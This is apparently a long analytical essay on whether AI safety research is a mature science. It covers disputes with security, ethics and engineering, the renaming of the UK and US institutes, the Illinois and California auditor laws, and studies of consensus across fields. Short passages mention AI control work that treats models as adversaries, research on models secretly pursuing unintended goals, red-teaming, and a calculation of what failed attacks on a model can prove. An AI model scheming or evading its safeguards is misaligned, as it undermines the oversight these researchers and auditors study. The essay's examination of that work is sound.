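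The dispute between safety engineers and AI safety researchers is mainly about standards, because they disagree about what has to be examined before anyone can call a system safe. It becomes a dispute about ownership if safety engineers claim that only people trained in their methods should examine systems, but Raji and Dobbe's criticism doesn't depend on that claim.

Computer security researchers are also wary of vague claims. When they call a system secure, they usually specify a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. An encryption scheme may be secure against someone who can intercept every message but not against someone who can also measure how long the computer takes to decrypt them. By the same standard, a company that says its chatbot resists misuse should say whether it means misuse by a curious teenager with ten minutes or by an expert team with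 a month and access to the model's parameters.

Safety researchers have adopted much of this approach. Red-teaming, in which testers play the part of hostile users, accounted for 422 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified. Researchers in a newer field called AI control treat the model as a possible adversary and ask whether their safeguards would hold if it tried to defeat them. They have to decide what to assume the model can do and knows, as security researchers do with human attackers, but they have much less experience to guide them, since security specialists can study thousands of real break-ins. AI control was still rare at academic conferences, with only two papers in Silva and Oduro's collection.

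Even researchers who measure the field have trouble separating AI safety from security. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety. Yet they chose a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning as one of their three venues specific to safety and ethics, and the model kept 112 of its 130 papers. In 2025 Lin, Sun and Shroff wrote a paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, to explain the difference. The dispute in this literature is over standards, with little sign of a contest for posts or departments. It is fairly mild, because safety researchers have mostly accepted that anyone who claims a system resists attack should describe the attacker.

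### Whether AI safety researchers accept one another's solutions

Disputes with other fields over who owns AI safety's problems don't show how far AI safety researchers agree among themselves. Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, but they may be using the term loosely. A better test of agreement is whether researchers in different groups recognise the same results as solutions.

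Researchers can agree on whether some narrow problems have been solved. If a team claims that its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and someone else gets the explanation from it in an afternoon, both will normally agree that the defence failed. Researchers have also designed tests whose results an expert can check. One is used in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This test, called sandwiching, uses a subject in which the model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. For example, a supervisor without medical training might try to get reliable medical answers from a model, and a doctor would then check them. Researchers with different theories of alignment can still accept the doctor's verdict.

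They are less likely to agree about what such a success shows. The aim is to supervise future systems in areas where no expert exists to check the answers. Anyone who calls the technique a solution has to assume that what worked with today's models will keep working with much more capable ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this assumption is independent of the experiment. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only one might present it as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Readers could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether that team had solved anything.

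Like the mayor who wanted to know what would happen if she cleaned up only one pollutant, AI safety researchers have data on almost none of the cases that matter. More years of observation would eventually help the mayor, but researchers cannot observe systems that nobody has built. They can, however, use each new generation of models to check some of the predictions made from the last.

Researchers disagree strongly about interpretability. It was the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's collection of safety papers, yet Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in the area. Other critics question particular results. Researchers sometimes train a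 simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model is processing a true statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes might be picking up something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Better experiments could answer this normal scientific criticism. But Hendrycks objects to the research programme itself, so another successful probe would be unlikely to change his mind.

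Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has met a similar objection. "Lessons from a Chimp" compares it to research on ape language in the 1970s. The paper warns that people who already fear rogue AI are prone to read too much into a model's behaviour, and that a small group of overlapping authors had written most of the papers on scheming. It takes the risk seriously and calls for stricter evidence. The two sides mostly agree on what the models did in the experiments but disagree about whether the behaviour shows anything like an intention, much as Wundt and the Würzburg psychologists disagreed about what a report of one's own thinking could show.

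Researchers who disagree about these results often lack a shared venue for settling their disagreements. Many publish first on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided machine-learning conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, adds that even a fast conference takes about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. Publishing on a forum gets quick comments from sympathetic readers, but it does less to show whether a result would persuade anyone else.

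Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an epistemic community, a group held together by shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They attribute this partly to web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. The field can be such a community and still contain rival schools, because people can share a worry, a funder and a website without agreeing on what would solve the problem. Similarly, the early electricians shared a philosophy of nature but disagreed about which effects mattered.

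Bo and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, comes closest to measuring disagreement about evidence, though it covers only one kind. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, an organisation that tries to bring the two fields together, so the sample is probably more open to other disciplines than the field as a whole. Participants rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of people's skills. Some methods involved human subjects, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

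In the study's statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human subjects 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives for serious risks that already exist. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. For a serious future risk such as extinction, these estimates imply a preference of about 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and only about 0.09 among technical researchers, who would rate the methods almost equally.

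The interviewees were more critical than these averages suggest. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and a policy specialist complained that many trials of how people use AI had poor controls. Another technical researcher admitted that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that their own work had assumed somebody else had already done this. A sociotechnical researcher said that AI safety had not yet matured into a field that accepts human studies as a necessary part of evaluation, which is a complaint about method that uses "matured" in the everyday sense.

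None of these questions covers whether interpretability researchers accept results in scalable oversight as solutions, or vice versa. A survey could test this directly by showing researchers from several groups the same ten prominent results and asking which problem, if any, each one had solved. If their answers mostly matched, the claim that alignment consists of rival schools would look much weaker, regardless of what ethicists and engineers thought of the field's borders.

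## Who may judge that an AI system is safe

Governments have started to decide who may test and audit AI systems, although researchers still disagree about what makes a system safe. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 about who may audit AI developers. Accountants, security testers, safety researchers and state agencies can all claim some of this work. In Abbott's terms, they are competing for legal jurisdiction, which brings fees and authority as well as recognition.

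### Two institutes that lost the word "safety"

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and that only governments could run tests that required very sensitive national security knowledge. The institute was to study four things: whether models could help criminals and weapon makers, how they might harm society, how well their safeguards worked, and whether people could lose control of them. Harm to society included biased outputs, discrimination and loss of privacy. "Safety" therefore covered the main concerns of both alignment and AI ethics.

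In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

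Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plans, unless the staff had done little of the work on bias. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He added that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit as a security issue, although many alignment researchers would call it the central problem of safety.

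The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warned that using frontier models (the most advanced ones) in defence could threaten national security, because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack. So people also disagree about what "security" covers.

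The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's original remit included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long.

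Under voluntary agreements with developers, the centre would still test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards. The published list of tasks did not mention individual rights or loss of control.

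Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views have some support, since the centre kept the tests for weapons and cyber-attacks but took on a different purpose.

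Neither government cited a new scientific result as its reason. Ministers can also change what a food agency works on, even if it has good methods for detecting bacteria. The new names therefore show that politicians disagree about which harms matter, but they are poor evidence about whether anyone can measure those harms.

### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, a company must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

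The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. An audit firm could meet these conditions whether it started out in accounting, security testing or AI research.

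Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack the necessary independence or experience with formal audits. The firm suggests that developers also consider cybersecurity auditors, who might acquire the missing expertise by 2028.

The companies facing audits had some influence on these rules. Illinois legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents in response to concerns from several groups, including the developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'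 *Show Your Work* (2026) describes heavy industry influence on those negotiations.

How much an auditor needs to know about AI depends on what the audit has to establish. The act requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must 
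give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The developer sets its own thresholds for these risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audits confirm that companies have complied with their own standards.

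Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that helps untrained people complete over 20 per cent more steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. An auditor could find out whether anyone tested for this beforehand, what the result was and who approved the release. An accountant used to examining internal controls could do much of this. But it would take other expertise to judge whether 20 per cent is a sensible limit, or whether the test predicts what a terrorist could do with the model.

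Some lawyers expect auditors to address these harder questions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes AI audits as verifying whether measures against risk work and evaluating judgements about a model's safety. An auditor who reported only on paperwork would probably not meet that description.

The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. American accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" as the name of an established set of rules for financial audits. Those rules could help an AI auditor plan the work, collect evidence and write a report, but they don't specify how much a model may help someone build a weapon. Accountants therefore have a good claim to the part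 of the audit that accepted standards cover, while safety researchers have their strongest claim where such standards are missing.

### California's registered auditors

California's governor approved two related laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. Individuals, companies, universities and non-profit groups may apply, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show that they can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable "metrics and methodologies". The agency has until January 2028 to set the detailed criteria. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

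Applicants must also tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. California therefore plans to recognise experts without first choosing the test they should apply. To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given the assessors or the state more authority, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. At first the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. In a later version, a state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. Legislators dropped both plans. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that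 followed an identified standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

These changes could reflect doubts about the available tests. But people who might sue a developer would have reason to oppose such a legal presumption even if the tests were excellent, and developers might not want a new state commission.

The other law, AB 1405, comes closer to licensing auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence, objectivity and integrity, and the agency can remove those who break them. The official summary mentions no exam or required degree, so registration may be better evidence of an auditor's honesty than of their ability to test a model.

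Accountants have already secured a special position. Licensed public accountants and their firms can be exempt from some reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This lets accountants enter the new market under their own profession's supervision. The summary mentions no similar arrangement for security testers or AI researchers, who have no comparable state board.

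### Both sides called the field new

The arguments over California's AB 1405 in 2025 show what some of the claimants wanted. The bill's author compared AI audits with financial audits, which reduce risk in capital markets. TechEquity Action, a supporter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), hoped for "a new professional sector of AI auditors". The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, replied that "the existing AI auditing ecosystem is immature".

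The alliance said that auditors lacked comprehensive standards for conducting audits, a robust framework for professional conduct, and sufficient resources. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can usually carry out themselves. This would have left its members with more control over the judgement of their own products, so the charge of immaturity was probably boundary-work in part. The charge may still have been true, and TechEquity Action also called AI auditing a relatively new field that needed structure and standards, but considered this a reason to pass the law.

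"Immature" here has a different meaning from Kuhn's. A legislature can write rules of conduct and pay for more auditors without waiting for any scientific achievement. Only the complaint about standards for audits might concern maturity in Kuhn's sense, though some of those standards would cover administrative matters such as record-keeping.

The two sides also had several kinds of harm in mind. As an example of what audits might prevent, TechEquity Action cited automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent that had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance. Someone who could investigate those errors by comparing the systems' decisions with the claimants' files might not know how to test whether a language model can help make a pathogen. The version of the bill debated in 2025 partly addressed this by requiring auditors to state which types of AI system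 they were enrolling to audit. There may be no single profession competent to judge "AI safety", simply because legislators use the term for such different problems.

### Other governments with a claim

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has empowered the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can assign this work to its AI Office or appoint experts, who must have technical expertise in AI and be independent of the developers. Cooley reports that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment.

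American federal agencies could also take over some of the work of state-approved auditors. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's own requirements if the state emergency agency finds the two substantially equivalent. Latham & Watkins points out that a future federal framework with its own audits might qualify. Auditors in Illinois could then lose their clients even if nobody had found fault with their methods.

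### The case that demand explains the contest

This competition might have little to do with the state of the science. Once Illinois requires an annual audit, rich companies have to pay somebody for it, and several professions have a reason to say they are best qualified. Oakland Privacy, another supporter of AB 1405, expected new markets to make people "pivot to fill the void". California prepared for such a market before requiring frontier developers to have independent audits, because legislators thought such requirements might follow.

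Aviation has accepted safety tests, but people still dispute who should judge whether an aircraft is safe. American rules require the structure of a large airliner to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing, and engineers know how to test this. Yet after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress had to reconsider how much certification work the regulator should leave to manufacturers' own employees. Part of that argument was about standards, since Boeing had made questionable assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But even if everyone had agreed on those assumptions, the question of who should approve an aircraft would have remained.

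The Illinois and California laws contain no counterpart to the wing test. This alone is weak evidence that no such test exists, because legislators often leave technical details to specialists, and a fixed test for AI might be out of date within months. Stronger evidence is that specialists and officials have described the methods as unfinished. In 2024 the American institute's plans listed a lack of standard metrics and "underdeveloped testing and validation methods" among the problems it had to address, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observed that year that audits were coming into use while their technical standards were still in development. It advised auditors without agreed standards to show their work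 so that others could evaluate it.

The British government had been equally cautious in 2023. It wrote that its institute would not designate any system as "safe", because evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities or establish that its safeguards worked. Testers may have improved their methods since these statements, but California has decided to let each applicant propose its own, which suggests that officials there still have no accepted methods to impose.

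### What a failed attack can prove

A small calculation shows why it is hard to certify that a model is safe. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and fail every time. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and resemble those that real users would make, the probability of 300 failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at most about 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. That result is compatible with about 10,000 successes if users made a million such attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures and may use methods the testers never tried, so the 1 per cent figure could be too low.

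Researchers in mature sciences face the same statistical limit. If a drug trial with 300 patients finds no case of liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. But drug regulators have established procedures for deciding what a trial has to show before they approve a medicine, and they collect reports of side effects afterwards. People who assess AI models have much less agreement to rely on when they choose how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be and what access to give them.

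Science alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how people weigh possible deaths against a model's benefits. Two experts could agree that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success but disagree about whether to release the model. A missing legal limit may therefore mean only that politicians have not made a difficult choice. It would be better evidence that the science is immature if competent assessors of the same model could not agree on how likely an attack was to succeed, or on what observations would settle the question.

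The Illinois audits may produce some evidence of this kind after 2028. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders may have trouble checking the findings, since developers can remove trade secrets from the published version and stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes. The act also requires only one audit a year of each developer. To find out whether assessors from different professions reach the same conclusions, the state or a developer would have to pay for a second, independent audit of the same model, preferably by people who had not seen the first.

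## What the cases have in common and where they differ

People fought over ownership in four of the five older cases and argued about standards in all five. AI safety, the field whose maturity is in question, comes last in the table.

| Case | Mature? | Ownership dispute | Standards dispute | What was at stake | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical research before Franklin | No | None known | Which effects a theory had to explain | Mostly reputation | Most electricians took up Franklin's theory |
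| Psychology and philosophy in Germany | Neither | Who should hold chairs of philosophy | What experiments can show about thinking and logic | A few dozen professorships | Separate chairs, while psychologists went on disagreeing |
| Statistics and machine learning | Statistics yes, machine learning unclear | Who leads data science | Whether to judge a model by its predictions | Posts, grants and a name | Shared methods and textbooks, but no formal settlement |
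| Bioethics and medicine | Medicine yes, bioethics perhaps not a science | Who decides about patients and experiments | What good ethics advice is | Authority over treatment and research | Laws and committees limit physicians, but hospital staff give most of the ethics advice |
| Chemistry and physics | Both | Who judges claims to new elements | What proves a discovery | Credit, names and the unions' authority | Joint criteria, still untried |
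| AI safety and its neighbours | In question | Who gets funding, sets the agenda and audits developers | Which harms count, and what shows that a system is safe | Grants, influence and legal authority | Unsettled |

### Something to fight over

Early electrical research is the only case without a serious ownership dispute, and it was an immature field. Statisticians, physicians, chemists and physicists all had such disputes even though their sciences had paradigms. These cases therefore give no reason to treat an ownership dispute as a sign of immaturity.

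In all four ownership disputes, each group also wanted something it could have only if another group went without, such as a chair, a research budget, the final decision about a ventilator or the right to say who had made an element. The electricians, by contrast, had no chairs or licences to lose.

In Germany and in statistics, the arguments about standards also began before the fight, which intensified only when there were posts and money to win. The same may happen among AI auditors when the Illinois audits begin.

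Five cases can't show that valuable territory is enough to start a dispute. Neighbouring sciences nearly always compete for posts and grants, and many seem to do so without a lasting dispute. To find out how often territory leads to one, we would have to look at neighbours that had a lot at stake but no dispute, and none of these cases fits that description.

### Whether both sides would accept the same solution

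All five cases include a dispute over standards, so a dispute alone doesn't separate mature fields from immature ones. How basic the disagreement is matters more. Chemists and physicists disagreed about whether a second laboratory must repeat an experiment, but they knew what an element was and how to reject a false claim. By contrast, Wundt and Külpe could not agree on whether the Würzburg studies were experiments, and before Franklin, electricians treated their rivals' best evidence as secondary.

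A practical test is whether both sides would accept the same finished piece of work as a solution. If they would, they can do normal science together, however much they dislike each other. If they would not, the field is probably either immature or in a revolution, and someone would have to look at its history to find out which.

Statistics fits this rule badly. Breiman and Cox argued about what a fitted model is for, one of the most basic questions in statistics, yet the field looks mature by Kuhn's other criteria. A defender of the rule could point out that the two men mostly agreed once somebody had specified the question.

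This defence only partly succeeds. Breiman and Cox never agreed on how far accurate prediction supports a conclusion about causes, which is a disagreement about solutions. Adjusting a rule to fit the case that breaks it is also risky, because with enough adjustments any rule will fit five cases. It is safer to count statistics as a mature field that had a fairly deep dispute over standards, and to accept that such disputes are an imperfect sign of immaturity.

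Machine learning researchers, by contrast, agreed on which methods worked but could not explain why. If the field was immature, a test based on disagreement would have missed it.

### The value of a weak sign and a strong one

How strongly an ownership dispute suggests that a field is immature depends on how common such disputes are in mature fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 immature fields and 60 of 100 mature ones have an ownership dispute. Of the 140 fields with a dispute, 80 are immature, or about 57 per cent. Learning that one of these 200 fields has a dispute should therefore raise the probability that it is immature only from 50 to 57 per cent.

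Now suppose that 80 of the immature fields have a deep dispute over standards, but only 10 of the mature ones do. Of the 90 fields with such a dispute, 80 are immature, or about 89 per cent. Disputes over standards are no more common in immature fields than ownership disputes were. They are stronger evidence of immaturity only because few mature fields have them.

The general rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

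odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the weak sign and 80/10, or 8, for the strong one. How likely immaturity seems after seeing either sign also depends on how likely it seemed before. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Probability of immaturity beforehand | After a sign found in 80% of immature and 60% of mature fields | After a sign found in 80% of immature and 10% of mature fields |
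|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |

The absence of an ownership dispute can also be evidence. In the figures for the weak sign, 20 immature fields and 40 mature ones have no dispute, so learning that a field has none would lower the probability that it is immature from 50 to 33 per cent. This 17-point fall is larger than the seven-point rise from learning that a field has a dispute. But anyone who had reasoned this way about electrical research in 1740 would have been misled, because the field was immature and had no ownership dispute.

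### Why chosen cases cannot supply the real figures

The five older cases don't show whether the share of mature fields with border disputes is closer to 60 in 100 or 10 in 100. Historians and journalists write about quarrels far more often than about departments that got on well. A writer looking for a mature science with a border dispute will find one at either rate.

Chemistry and physics therefore show only that the figure is above zero, which is not enough to distinguish a likelihood ratio of 8 from one of 1.3.

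Having only a few cases would be a problem even if they were a random sample. Suppose a researcher sampled three mature fields at random and found a dispute in two of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mature fields with disputes would run from about 9 to 99 per cent.

The fields also differ in age, which makes their disputes hard to compare. Physicists have had more than 150 years, and many neighbouring fields, in which to quarrel, while a field founded twenty years ago has had little time. A fair comparison would count disputes per pair of neighbouring fields per decade. Hindsight also affects how we judge maturity, because we now know that Franklin's theory won and that psychologists were still arguing in the 1920s.

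A better study, which nobody appears to have done, would choose pairs of neighbouring fields at random from a list, perhaps taken from a library catalogue, before anyone had looked for disputes. One group of assessors would judge each field's maturity from its textbooks and research papers. A second group, unaware of those judgements, would search journals and the minutes of learned societies for disputes in a fixed period, and record what was at stake and whether the two sides accepted the same solutions.

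### Comparisons of consensus across many fields

Researchers have compared large numbers of fields in other ways. Cole (1983), in *The Hierarchy of the sciences?*, brought together seven years of his empirical studies of the natural and social sciences. Part of his evidence concerned how much grant reviewers agree. In one experiment, he and two colleagues took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, half of which had been funded, and had them reviewed a second time.

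Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) report in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* that Cole concluded the ranking of the sciences from "hard" to "soft" was at least partly a myth. Physicists have a larger and firmer core of knowledge, as their consistent university textbooks show, but Cole found that agreement was equally low in all disciplines at the research front, where scientists judge new work. Biancani writes in *A Hard Science is Good to Find* that Cole had reviewed seven ways to measure how developed a field's paradigm is, and none reliably matched the usual ranking.

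If physicists disagree about new proposals as much as economists do, as Cole's result suggests, then a dispute over which line of research is promising is weak evidence about a field's maturity. But a reviewer can think a proposal unpromising and still accept the result if the experiment works. Disagreement over finished work is therefore better evidence, and disagreement over older results that everyone has had time to check is better still.

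In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) looked for signs of a paradigm in the words researchers use. They took the titles and abstracts of a 5 per cent random sample of articles in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, psychology, economics, sociology and political science from a large database covering 1991 to 2011. The sample contained 167,959 articles.

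Their measure of consensus assumes that researchers who share problems and methods will keep using the same words:

consensus = 1 − (entropy of the word frequencies / log V)

V is the number of different words in the sample. Entropy reaches its maximum, log V, when authors use every word equally often. If a field used only four words, all equally often, its consensus would be 0. If it used one of them 85 per cent of the time and the other three 5 per cent each, its consensus would be about 0.58.

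Evans and colleagues also divided the articles into three-year periods and compared the vocabulary of each period with that of the next. They took a high turnover of words as a sign of rapid discovery. To measure stability, they repeated the comparison with more weight on frequent words, to see whether a field kept its central vocabulary.

The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures, and the ranking by consensus was close to the traditional one, with physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. Surprisingly, chemistry had a higher turnover of words than physics, and economics had a more stable core than biology. Across the eight disciplines, consensus was closely associated with stability (R² = 0.95) and less closely with rapid discovery (R² = 0.69).

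Sample size may explain part of the ranking. In a very short text almost every word occurs only once, so the consensus score is close to 0. As a text gets longer, common words recur and the score tends to rise, even if the authors agree no more than before. The physics sample grew from about 450,000 words in the first period to 980,000 in the last, and the political science sample from 17,000 to 60,000. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples and with phrases in place of single words, but those checks do not necessarily remove this effect. Biancani, who compared abstracts from seven departments at Stanford University, found that medicine papers resembled their nearest neighbours more than physics papers did, and she suspected that this was partly because there were so many medicine papers.

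Evans and colleagues did not measure borders either. They wrote that disciplines have poorly defined borders and that even members debate what belongs inside them, but they treated this as a sampling problem. For most disciplines, they used only journals categorized under the discipline's name alone. Physics and chemistry have no such category, so they combined several core subfields and left out applied and multidisciplinary journals, which publish work that spans disciplines. The main analysis therefore excluded many of the papers in which a border dispute would be easiest to see.

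Fanelli and Glänzel compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines, published at the start of 2012. They measured features that might reflect consensus, including a paper's number of authors, its length, the age of its references and how often papers cited the same works. Again, none of the measures concerned borders between fields. On most of them, the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences. This suggests that consensus is a matter of degree, and that "mature" and "immature" are convenient labels for the two ends of a range.

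Dias, Gerlach and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines*, which measured how similar the language of different fields is across almost 20 million papers. But this doesn't measure disputes, because two fields might use nearly the same words and get on well, or use quite different words and fight over a professorship.

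### A simulation of rival schools

In *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) asked why fields with many rival schools seem to progress slowly. They wrote a computer simulation in which 100 scientists look for the correct answer to one question. Each scientist's current answer is a point on a plane, and the correct answer is at the centre of the square where they all start.

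At each step, a scientist keeps moving in her chosen direction while the results of her research pull her towards the centre. She also adjusts her direction to match the average of colleagues whose answers are close enough to her own, and random noise disturbs her path. Balietti and colleagues varied the radius within which other scientists could influence her. When it was at least 0.15, in a starting square with sides of 1, the scientists almost always reached a consensus near the correct answer within 2,000 steps. When it was smaller, they formed separate clusters and stayed further from the correct answer on average.

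In a second experiment, Balietti and colleagues set the initial number of clusters and their distance from the correct answer. When scientists began in more clusters, it took longer for three-quarters of them to get close to the answer, especially when only near neighbours influenced one another. Starting closer to the answer hardly changed the number of clusters later on. Balietti and colleagues concluded that fragmentation slows progress, and that progress does not reduce fragmentation.

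The second half of that conclusion seems to contradict Kuhn, who thought that a striking success ends the competition between schools. But the simulated scientists never know whether they have found the answer, or whether a distant cluster is closer to it than they are. Franklin won over other electricians partly because they could see that he had explained the Leyden jar. The simulation leaves out this kind of recognition, so it can't show that recognition has no effect.

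All the simulated scientists also belong to one field and want to answer the same question. They have no professorships to lose and no neighbouring discipline to deal with, so the simulation applies to rival schools but not to ownership disputes. It does suggest that disagreement can last because people listen only to those who already agree with them. AI safety researchers who publish mainly on web forums among sympathetic readers may be in a similar position. If so, some of their disagreement reflects who reads whom, and they might settle it without new discoveries.

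### Which disputes over AI safety are evidence

Most ownership disputes over AI safety are weak evidence about the maturity of the science. Ministers renamed two institutes for political reasons, and accountants and security testers would compete for audit fees even if there were an agreed test for a safe model. The complaints about money and credit resemble the statisticians' complaints about data science. Such disputes also occur in sciences with paradigms whenever there is enough money to divide.

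The standards disputes with neighbouring fields all provide some evidence about maturity, though some provide more than others. Security researchers asked safety researchers to specify the kind of attacker they had in mind, and many now do. If members of a field can adopt a neighbouring field's standard, they have at least some ability to agree, so this dispute is, if anything, slight evidence of maturity.

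Safety engineers want to examine the whole hospital, while many safety researchers test only the model. Both could be right, because they are answering different questions, as the hospital manager and the mayor were. The dispute would suggest that the science is immature if both groups had the same information about the same hospital and still could not agree on what would show that its system was safe.

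Disputes with AI ethics researchers are partly about which harms matter most. Mature fields can have such disputes too, as medicine did when physicians and their critics disagreed over experiments on patients. The objection to reward modelling is stronger evidence that the science is immature, because the critics reject the proposed solution as well as the priorities. The argument over benchmarks that track general capability is similar, because researchers disagree about whether a higher score is progress in safety.

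The best evidence that the science is immature comes from disagreement among safety researchers themselves, though Cole's findings weaken some of it. When Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided, he is judging where a line of research is likely to lead, and physicists apparently disagree about such things as much as anyone. Safety researchers also disagree about whether a finished experiment on today's models solves anything for later ones. That disagreement is more significant because it is about whether a problem has been solved.

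Researchers do, however, agree on solutions to some narrower problems. Work on attacking and defending current models therefore looks much more like normal science than attempts to show that a far more capable system will be safe do. A revolution is a less likely explanation for the deeper disagreement, because it is hard to name an earlier achievement that most safety researchers once built on.

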